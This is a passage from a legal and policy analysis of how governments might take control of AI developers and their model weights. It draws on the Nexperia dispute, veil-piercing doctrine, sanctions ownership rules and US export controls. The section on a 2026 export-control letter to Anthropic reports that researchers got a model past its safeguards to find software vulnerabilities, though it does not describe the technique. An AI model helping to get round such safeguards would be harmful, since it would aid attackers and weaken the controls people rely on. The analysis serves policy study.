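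Separately, the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that can intervene in badly run companies, suspended Zhang on 7 October. It also appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. Yuching still owns those shares but cannot vote them. It kept the remaining share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

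Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, arguing that the process was unfair because the Enterprise Chamber made its first decisions in a single day, 1 October, without hearing Wingtech's side (Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*).

### The Chinese subsidiaries break away

On 4 October China blocked exports of Nexperia's finished products. Honda had to stop making some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

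That month the Chinese subsidiaries also stopped following instructions from the headquarters in Nijmegen, which accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts. The Chinese side blamed the headquarters for interrupting wafer shipments to Dongguan and said this had hurt production and deliveries.

China eased its export ban after President Trump met President Xi in late October. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order as a "show of goodwill", although Nexperia still had to inform him of certain transfers. According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a member from the Volt party agreed that the state had needed to intervene but compared the minister to a driver who had floored the accelerator without updating his navigation.

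The company remained divided after the order was suspended, because the court's measures were still in force. On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal inquiry. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. It also saw indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation as sanctions approached, cut the powers of European managers and stopped honouring agreements with the ministry. At the hearing, his lawyers had described him as a successful businessman guiding the company through geopolitical trouble. The court has not yet decided whether there was mismanagement.

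By then each half of the company was replacing the other. The Chinese units began looking for new wafer suppliers in the last quarter of 2025. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reports an executive's claim that the units reached mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cut-off. The claim was made at the company's own product launch, and it does not show how many chips the units can make or at what cost. Meanwhile, Nijmegen was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and at outside manufacturers.

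Neither side can see all of the other's accounts. Nexperia said its requests for financial information about the Chinese units had received no substantive response (Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026)). Wingtech's auditor could not verify 57 per cent of Wingtech's assets, most of them in parts of Nexperia that Wingtech could not access.

The split has been expensive for both Nexperia and Wingtech. Nexperia recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The losses were more than half of its revenue for the year, which held steady at $2.04 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, Wingtech's revenue fell 93 per cent to 2.1 billion yuan, and it lost 623 million yuan.

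### Rival court orders

In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan. It alleged that the executives had helped enforce discriminatory measures that the Netherlands had imposed. Wingtech demanded 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and the return of its control over Nexperia.

In August the Dongguan court froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) pending trial. The freeze covers the shares that Nexperia and its equipment arm, ITEC, hold in five Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reported that the freeze bars any sale, transfer or restructuring of those shares until August 2029. Nexperia answered that the order affected only companies already operating outside its governance, so its daily business would continue. That is fair, but a settlement that divided the Chinese businesses would now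 need the court's cooperation.

Nexperia then brought its own $2 billion damages claim in the Netherlands against Wingtech, Nexperia China, Zhang Xuezheng and others. It alleged that Nexperia China had operated under Wingtech's control, outside Nexperia's governance, since October 2025. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that on 2 November the Court of The Hague barred Nexperia China from using a Chinese judgment within the EU to limit Nexperia's enforcement of its intellectual property rights.

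Two days later Wingtech disclosed a proposal that it said had come from the court-appointed officials running Nexperia. Under this "Two Circles" plan, Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies, and outside investors would take a controlling stake in the rest. Wingtech called the plan expropriation. The officials replied that Wingtech had misrepresented confidential talks, and denied that they were trying to split up the company.

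On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber allowed the officials to sound out investors and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them. It also gave Wingtech seven days to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. One sought to have the Dutch inquiry called off, and the other demanded all of Nexperia B.V.'s shares free of charge if the inquiry went ahead. According to Nexperia, the court found an "abuse of law". According to Wingtech's filing, described in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), most breaches carry a penalty of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million for each obligation and €300 million in total.

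A daily penalty of €5 million would reach the €100 million limit in 20 days. The overall limit slightly exceeds Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of the year, so the penalties are a serious threat if the Netherlands can collect them. Yuching's shares in Nexperia are the obvious property for a Dutch court to target. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

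By late 2026 the two sides had divided the company roughly as follows:

| Asset | Who has it | What decided this |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in Nexperia B.V. | The court's administrator | Dutch court order |
| European and South-East Asian operations | Nijmegen | Legal order, with local managers' cooperation |
| Patents and trademarks | Nexperia B.V. | Legal title, which Dutch courts protect in the EU |
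| Wafers from outside China | Nijmegen | Control of supply |
| Dongguan plant, staff and bank accounts | The Chinese units and Wingtech | Location and local management |
| Shares in the five Chinese companies | Nexperia and ITEC, but frozen | Legal title, limited by a Chinese court |
| Knowledge of how to package and test the chips | Both sides | Each kept its own staff |

### Whether structure or a second state did the work

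Gazprom's corporate manoeuvre failed within days, while the loss of Russian gas cost billions. That loss depended little on corporate structure. Uniper, another German company, had the same supplier but no Russian parent trying to liquidate it. Its main shareholder was the Finnish company Fortum, and it bought more than half of its imported gas from Russia. When deliveries stopped, Uniper also had to buy replacement gas at market prices, and Germany nationalised it too, with support of up to €34.5 billion.

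Nexperia's shareholder votes did not give its head office in Nijmegen control of the plant in Dongguan, even though the corporate structure should have favoured the Dutch authorities. The Dutch company owned all or nearly all of each Chinese subsidiary, and no foundation, special share or separate patent company limited its rights as owner.

Local managers can resist for a while without a government's help, as Allen Wu did at Arm China, but both main shareholders opposed him. At Nexperia, Wingtech supported the Chinese managers, and a Chinese court froze the shares that the head office in Nijmegen might have used to remove them. China's export ban also gave the Dutch minister a reason to back down that no subsidiary could have created alone.

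The Chinese government deserves only part of the credit. The ban hurt because so much packaging took place in Dongguan, and the Chinese units could survive only by finding other wafers. China also did not get Wingtech everything it wanted. A year after the minister acted, Zhang was still suspended and Wingtech could not vote its shares.

In the example group, the nearest equivalent to Nexperia's Dongguan plant is the American operating company, which has the staff and the data centres. If Ireland seized the IP holding company, the US government could protect the operating company much as China protected the plant. If the US government took over instead, the Irish directors would have far less leverage because they have no factory that Americans need, and Ireland would have to decide whether a backup file was worth a dispute with the US. A duty to keep supplying a seized company would work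 only on suppliers that the government could compel, so it would not have made Gazprom deliver gas.

### Why weights behave differently from gas and chips

Customers burn gas and build chips into cars, so they need new deliveries, and a supplier can harm them by withholding them. But a government with a working copy of a model's weights can keep using it without further deliveries.

Germany needed replacement gas every day from the start of Russia's cut-off. The closest match is therefore a licensor switching off hosted access. A ban on new AI chips or spare parts could also hurt a captured developer, but slowly, because its existing machines would keep working.

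Because model weights can be copied, an AI developer could also split with less disruption than Nexperia, whose halves each had to spend months replacing what the other had kept. If both halves of the developer had the weights and enough chips, both could serve customers on the first day. They would compete mainly for researchers and for the computing power to train the next model.

Germany could keep a gas storage site by refusing to approve its sale. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous model would be in a weaker position, because managers abroad could keep running their copy of the model if their own government protected them.

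## Legal tests that look past the separate company

Germany and the Netherlands each took control of a company that owned the subsidiaries they cared about. A government that controls only one company in the example group, such as the operating company, needs another legal ground to reach the rest. The proof required varies widely between grounds. Courts usually require evidence of abuse to pierce the corporate veil, while a sanctions official may need to show only a 50 per cent shareholding.

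### Veil piercing and the need for an existing obligation

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US government wanted a food company to help pay for cleaning up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan that its subsidiary had run. The Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable merely because it owns a subsidiary and supervises it in the normal way. A court could pierce the veil if the group had misused the corporate form for a wrongful purpose, notably fraud. The parent could also be liable for its own acts if its staff had managed the plant's pollution. One of the parent's managers, who held no job at the subsidiary, had been conspicuously involved in the plant's environmental affairs, so the Court sent the case back to have his role examined further.

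The second ground would probably be more useful to a government. If the Delaware parent's executives decide who may open the encrypted backup in Dublin, the parent itself is handling the weights, and a law that regulates anyone who handles them applies to it directly.

Piercing also normally goes upwards, from a company to its owner. A creditor of the operating company would have to go up to the parent and then down into the Irish company. In *Manichaean Capital v. Exela* (2021), Delaware's Court of Chancery accepted that the downward step, called reverse piercing, is possible, but only in exceptional cases.

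The leading English case, the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), is narrower. It arose from a divorce in which Michael Prest's wife sought, as part of her settlement, seven properties held by the Petrodel companies, which he owned and controlled. IndiaCorpLaw's *Petrodel v Prest* (2013) explains that Lord Sumption separated two principles that earlier judges had confused. Under the concealment principle, a court identifies the real actors behind a company without piercing the corporate veil. Under the evasion principle, it disregards the company because someone has used it to defeat a right that already exists against him.

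Only evasion counts as piercing. It applies to a person who is already under a legal restriction or "an existing legal obligation or liability", a phrase from the judgment quoted in Counsel's *Stripping away the veil of deceit*. Lord Sumption's examples include *Jones v Lipman* (1962), in which a man agreed to sell some land, then changed his mind and transferred it to a company he controlled. The judge ordered both the man and the company to complete the sale.

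This requirement protects most restructuring done before a trigger. Suppose the operating company assigned its models to a Dublin company in 2024 and the government first demanded them in 2027. In 2024 the operating company had no duty to give the government its models, so the assignment did not evade one, even if an email proved that the directors were worried about a takeover. If the operating company instead received a valid order on Monday and moved its only copy to a new affiliate on Tuesday, the case would be much more like *Jones v Lipman*.

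A developer that restructured the day after a government ultimatum would probably lose before an investment tribunal, which asks whether the dispute was foreseeable. It might win under *Prest*, because an ultimatum with no legal force does not create an obligation. An Irish court does not have to follow *Prest*, but it would find the reasoning persuasive.

Yasmin Prest still won, because the court declared that the companies held the seven properties on a resulting trust for her husband, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013). This kind of trust can arise when one person pays for property and puts it in another's name without meaning to give it away. The judges inferred that her husband had provided the money, partly because he had been so obstructive about the facts.

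A government running the operating company could try the same argument, claiming that the Irish company holds the models on behalf of the company that made them. The Irish company pays for the research under a written contract, which is good evidence that it owns the results. The argument would be stronger if the Irish company had never paid the invoices, or had paid nothing for the first models.

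### Whether a state can undo the transfer

Most American states let a creditor undo a transfer that a debtor made to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. A creditor can also challenge a transfer if the debtor received less than reasonable value and was already insolvent or became insolvent because of the transfer. The usual deadline is four years.

These laws protect creditors. The model statute defines a creditor as someone with a claim, meaning a right to payment. A power to take over a developer, or to order it to supply a model, is not a right to payment, so a government with only these powers cannot use these laws to challenge a transfer, however suspicious it looks.

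The US government is often a creditor because companies owe it taxes. If the operating company owed $2 billion and had given away its models to avoid paying, the government could sue. A federal statute gives it up to six years to challenge a transfer made with that intent. But it would generally recover no more than it was owed, so the group could pay the $2 billion and keep the models in Dublin.

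If the government controlled the operating company and the company were insolvent, the government's managers could put it into bankruptcy, where it could undo some of its earlier transfers for the benefit of its creditors. The bankruptcy code covers transfers made in the previous two years, and state law often reaches further back. The managers would have to show either fraudulent intent or both insolvency and a low price, and they could not show either if the developer was profitable and received a fair buy-in. They might also need an Irish court to recognise the American judgment before they could enforce it in Ireland.

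### Control in wartime, investment review and competition law

In *Daimler v Continental Tyre* (1916), the House of Lords considered who controlled a company instead of whether anyone had abused it. Continental was an English company, but Germans held all but one of its shares and all its directors lived in Germany. When it sued Daimler for an unpaid bill during the First World War, Daimler argued that paying would mean trading with the enemy. Most of the judges accepted that an English company could take on an enemy character if the people who actually controlled it lived in an enemy country or acted on enemy instructions.

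*Daimler* did not require proof that the Germans had formed the company to deceive anyone. A government could use the same approach to treat the Irish company as American, since it takes its instructions from a parent in the United States. But *Daimler* only settled how the law should classify a company. It did not give Britain any property in Germany, just as the seizure of General Aniline did not give the United States any property in Basel.

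The US rules on foreign investment define control very broadly, as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, whether or not anyone uses that power. It can come from a majority stake, a dominant minority stake, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement to act together. Important matters include selling the company's main assets, moving its research facilities and ending its major contracts.

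Under this definition, the Delaware parent clearly controls both subsidiaries. The Irish company might also have some control over the operating company, because it can withdraw the licence the business depends on. The definition would also cover founders who hold one special share with half the votes, whom a test based on the number of shares would miss. Its weakness is uncertainty, since lawyers can argue for months about whether a minority investor's veto amounts to control. Officials reviewing an acquisition can usually tolerate that delay better than officials facing an emergency.

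EU competition law treats companies that act as one business as a single undertaking. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a parent owning all of a subsidiary is presumed to have decisive influence over it. The parent has to prove otherwise and rarely succeeds.

Liability can also pass from parent to subsidiary. After the European Commission fined Daimler for its part in a price-fixing cartel among truck makers, a Spanish customer, Sumal, sued Daimler's Spanish subsidiary for damages. In *Sumal v Mercedes Benz Trucks España* (2021), the court allowed such claims if parent and subsidiary belong to the same economic unit and the subsidiary's business has a concrete link to the infringement. In the example group, licensing the models is so closely connected to selling access to them that a European claimant could probably hold the Irish company liable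 for the parent's misconduct. The claimant would get money, but a rule about who pays does not settle who must hand over a decryption key.

### The 50 per cent rules

American sanctions replace most of these arguments with a numerical ownership test. If people or companies under full blocking sanctions together own at least 50 per cent of another company, directly or indirectly, the sanctions cover that company too, even if no official knows it exists.

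In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, adopted the same threshold for its Entity List of foreign parties that need special licences. Previously, restrictions on a listed company covered its branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries. Listed companies could form new subsidiaries faster than officials could name them, and BIS kept having to publish further rules to add them. The new Affiliates Rule covers any foreign company that listed companies own by half or more. The Federal Register (2025) gives an example with two tiers:

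1. Company A and Company B are both on the list. A owns 35 per cent of Company C, and B owns 15 per cent.
2. Together they own 35 + 15 = 50 per cent of C, so the restrictions cover C.
3. C owns 50 per cent of Company D. Because the rule already covers C, it covers D as well.

The rule tests each tier of ownership separately, so it covers D even though A and B together have an economic interest of only 50% × 50% = 25 per cent in it. If B sold one percentage point of C, their combined stake in C would fall to 49 per cent, and the rule would no longer cover C or D. Where A and B face different licence requirements, the stricter ones apply to C.

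The rule depends on ownership alone. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, a listed company that has board seats or management rights in another company but owns less than half its shares does not bring that company under the rule. BIS treats such ties as a warning sign requiring further checks. An exporter that knows a listed company is among the owners but cannot determine its percentage must resolve the doubt, get a licence or find an exception.

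The rule was in force for six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. On the final day of the suspension, the bureau published an extension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) says that the bureau has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, so it will take effect again after that date unless the bureau acts again.

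Diplomacy explains the timing of the suspension better than anything regulators learned about corporate structures. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earths, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), and the suspension's new end date matches the end of the trade truce. A state can therefore give up a workable ownership test as a trade concession.

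A takeover statute could borrow the 50 per cent threshold, but it would then reach only the company it named and the companies below it. A statute that named the Delaware parent and every company it owned at least half of would cover the whole example group. If it named only the operating company, it would miss the Irish company, which is a sister and not a subsidiary, unless it also covered companies with the same owner.

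A clear threshold also encourages people to stay just below it, as ByteDance did when it kept 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American joint venture. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has tried to discourage this by warning in its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) that it looks at practical and economic reality when someone under sanctions gives up property only on paper. The Russian businessman Vladimir Potanin, for example, transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each benefiting one of his young children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from moving through American banks.

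The warning signs include a price that unrelated parties would not agree to, a transfer close to the date of the sanctions, a needlessly complex structure, and a former owner who stays involved. If the Delaware parent sold the Irish company to a friendly foundation for one euro a week before a takeover, and the parent's executives kept the decryption key, the sale could show all four signs.

The guidance makes the test harder to evade but also harder to apply. The law firm Davis Polk complains that it offers no limiting principle to keep this exception from overriding the 50 per cent rule. OFAC says that the document has no force of law and that no single factor is decisive. A bank can deal with that uncertainty by refusing the transaction, but refusing to deal does not help a government that wants to use a model.

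### American models in Singapore

*OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) describes Financial Times reporting that OpenAI and Google have confirmed they supply AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales are legal, although all three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

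The 1260H list restricts what the Pentagon itself buys, and the Affiliates Rule does not extend it. Even if the rule were not suspended, a company's place on the 1260H list alone would not subject its Singapore subsidiary to export restrictions. An ownership test can extend a restriction to a subsidiary only if the list it applies to carries that restriction.

The case still shows the trouble with naming single companies. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares the case with the spyware market, where vendors have set up subsidiaries across borders to avoid one country's controls. The Israeli firm QuaDream, for instance, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. The article recommends regulating subsidiaries, resellers and investors together, expanding the Affiliates Rule, and tracking people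 who move from a restricted company to a new one.

In the meantime, the decision rests largely with the sellers. OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba in June 2026 because it suspected them of distillation, or training a rival model on another model's answers. A developer can suspend users faster than a regulator can add a name to a list, but it can also decide not to.

An order against the example group would have the same gap if it named only the companies that existed when an official signed it. The parent could form another Irish company the following week and assign the models to it.

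### Anti-avoidance in the EU Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, is meant to cover corporate structures that don't exist yet. It applies to a company that passes certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU and either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion. Article 13 forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to stay below the thresholds. Once the Commission designates a company, the article also bars it from any conduct that undermines effective compliance with its main duties, whether by contract, technology or other means.

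The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids some disputes by defining an "undertaking" to include all companies in a group under common control. ByteDance challenged its designation as a gatekeeper under the Act, arguing partly that most of its market value came from China. The General Court rejected the challenge in July 2024.

A similar clause in an AI law would largely remove the difficulty in *Prest*. Even before any trigger, developers would have a duty not to arrange their companies to defeat the law. A later transfer to Dublin could then breach an existing obligation.

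The article's two approaches require different proof. A ban on splitting a business *in order to* escape a law requires proof of purpose, and the example group could use years of tax advice to show that it had a different purpose. The other approach, a ban on anything that undermines compliance, depends on effects, so it could cover the change-of-control clause regardless of what the lawyers intended. It could also cover many ordinary arrangements, since almost any foreign subsidiary makes some government order harder to carry out. A workable version would probably have to name the effects it prohibits, such as leaving the operating company without the right to run its own models.

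### Affiliates in the AI statutes

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, counts affiliates' revenue toward the threshold for its heaviest duties. Those duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law defines an affiliate in the usual way, by control.

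Suppose the example group moved all its training into a new company that earned only $100 million a year in research fees. The new company would still count as large, because the law would add the $30 billion its sister company earned from customers.

But although the law adds up the whole group's revenue, it imposes the duties only on the developer, which has to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. In the example group, the developer is the operating company. The Irish company might count as one too, since it commissions the research and arguably starts the training. If it only bought finished models, it would probably have no duties under these provisions, even though it would hold the backup.

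Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, a developer that transferred its full intellectual property rights in a model, keeping none, also transferred its duties to the new owner. The example group's operating company would have kept its duties because it received a licence back. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, including the revenue threshold of $500 million. For Illinois' SB 315 and any other state measure on frontier developers, it is important to check whether affiliates must also comply or only count towards the size test.

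The EU AI Act regulates a model's provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act does not add up affiliates' spending or revenue to decide which models it covers. The Irish company has its models developed by the operating company, which does the research under contract. If European customers buy the models under the Irish company's name, it is probably the provider, even though it has only a handful of staff.

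Group structure could also affect the penalty. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be $450 million if only the Irish company's $15 billion in royalties counted, and $900 million if the group's $30 billion in sales counted. The Commission would presumably argue that the group is a single economic unit and that the larger figure applies.

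These laws already contain definitions that a law on intervention could reuse, though none of the laws lets a government take over a developer. The California definition shows how easily a legislature can count a developer's affiliates without imposing obligations on them.

### The case for regulating developers as entities

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that regulation should start with the developer. They oppose laws that apply only when a particular model passes a technical threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations but outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding. It is also getting harder to say what counts as training. A regulator has to decide, for example, whether to include computing power used to produce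 artificial training data or in a failed run.

They add that some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign spy steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. They would therefore regulate a company's whole conduct, much as financial regulators do. Their sample law covers any "individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They expect lawmakers would rarely need to change such a threshold, because leading companies change more slowly than leading models.

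They anticipate the objection that a developer could divide its spending among several companies. In the example group, research costs $10 billion a year. If eleven companies shared that cost equally, each would spend about $909 million, and none would reach the threshold on its own.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with such tricks before. They cite veil piercing and substantive consolidation, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets of several companies. Labour law has an "integrated enterprise" test based on shared management, operations and ownership, and banking law has tests of common control. They also expect evasion to be particularly obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

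Some items on that list are more reliable than others. Veil piercing would be a poor defence against a split made before the law applied, for the reasons in *Prest*. Substantive consolidation is rare and requires a bankruptcy. The labour and banking tests are much more promising because they depend on how companies operate and who controls them, and don't require proof of fraud. Officials can also recognise obvious evasion and still be unable to stop it, as BIS was with listed companies' new subsidiaries. Adding "together with its affiliates" to the sample law would deal with the eleven companies more reliably than any of these doctrines.

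Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop, models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, and a law that covers only the biggest spenders would miss their developers. They answer that the biggest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but they admit they have no very good answer for the other developers. A spending test would also miss a company that buys or inherits a powerful model without training one. If the Irish company left the group with its backup, for example, it would have a frontier model and almost no research budget.

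A definition based on common control would cover the Irish company until it left. It could also make the Delaware parent responsible for what happens in Dublin, and American officials can fine the parent in the United States.

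## Powers that attach to the technology or to people

A government can avoid most arguments about affiliates by regulating the model weights themselves, or whoever can obtain them. An export control applies to anyone who sends the weights abroad, and an order to produce them applies to anyone who can obtain them. American officials could use both against the example group without proving that the Irish company was a sham.

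### When sending a file to an affiliate is an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover most civilian technology with possible military uses. They apply to four kinds of transaction.

| Transaction | Meaning | In the example group |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States | The operating company copies weights to Dublin |
| Re-export | Sending it from one foreign country to another | The Irish company sends its copy to Singapore |
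| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | A French engineer on a work visa opens the weights in California |
| In-country transfer | Changing the user or the use within one foreign country | The Irish company gives its copy to another Dublin firm |

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exporting to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner", so the transfer is an export even though the Delaware parent owns the recipient. The operating company would also be exporting if it sent the file to its own employee in Dublin.

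Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most ordinary technology can go to Ireland without one.

Encryption complicates export control of the Dublin backup. Under section 734.18 of the regulations, sending technology abroad is generally not an export if it is encrypted to a federal security standard all the way to the recipient and does not go to Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. Handing over the key is then the regulated step. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* requires the same authorisation for using "access information", such as a password, to release technology as for exporting that technology. An official trying to keep a usable model out of Ireland would therefore need to know the location of both the key and the file.

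### The US control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list as entry 4E091. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial unless the destination was on a short list of allies. Ireland was on that list, so the example group could probably have kept its backup in Dublin.

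The rule also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad on certain American chips. If the Irish company had trained a large model in Ireland on Nvidia hardware, US law would have applied to the weights even if no American engineer had worked on the model.

The control did not cover published weights, or closed models trained with less computing power than the largest published model. If somebody published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer would be exempt. BIS did not believe that any model yet met the conditions for control.

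The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the entry for weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American developer can therefore usually send its weights to an Irish affiliate without a licence, unless the government has told it that it needs one, as it told one developer in June 2026.

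### The letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only a few trusted partners received Mythos 5. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and their report reached the government.

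On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to any destination or any foreign person. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than the penalty for breaching a Defense Production Act order.

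Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains, but never to cut off all foreigners from a product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases:

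- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will help military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both fit Lutnick's order awkwardly. The second concerns particular countries, but the order covered Canadians as much as Russians. On the first, four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked whether rival models had the same capability. Anthropic later said that every model it tested, including its much weaker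 Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, which could make the next such order less disruptive in the United States.

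On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom the company may have needed to fix the problem. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the government computing power for joint research, staff to work alongside official testers, and early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

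The government stopped a leading model within hours, without acquiring shares, voting rights or a copy of the model. Export controls don't entitle the government to use a model or direct research on the next one, but the pressure they created helped it get early access that it couldn't have demanded under the same statute.

The same letter to the example group's operating company would have closed its service and blocked new versions from reaching Dublin. It would have had less effect on the existing backup, because an "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it. BIS would probably have had to send the Irish company a separate letter.

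No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's account is not neutral. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but negotiated instead of suing.

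### Whether remote access to a model is an export

When a customer in Toronto asks Claude a question, the customer receives text and the model's weights stay on the server. Lutnick's letter covered this exchange only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting or releasing it, and BIS had said for years that similar services were not exports.

Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. It also draws a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a patient engineer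 could work out some of the source code from it.

That comparison is an answer to the government's best argument, that distillation from a model's outputs may eventually reveal some of what the weights contain. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answer one. The government could reply that distillation is already happening on a large scale, as Anthropic itself has complained.

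Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that the government could also treat some of a model's answers as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably covers an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. This would justify controlling dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

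Sanctions law already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, and BIS had argued for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill has not become law, and BIS's support for it would weaken any claim that the agency already had this power.

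BIS's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres instead regulates how the chips are used. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of computing power, on BIS's measure of processing performance, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule also binds anyone who later holds the chips, including an operator that did not import them.

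It would not currently stop the example group from serving American or European customers from Ireland. But a developer that built Irish data centres to keep its models out of the US government's control would equip the centres with American chips, and BIS now claims continuing authority over how owners use such chips.

### Transferred copies and published weights

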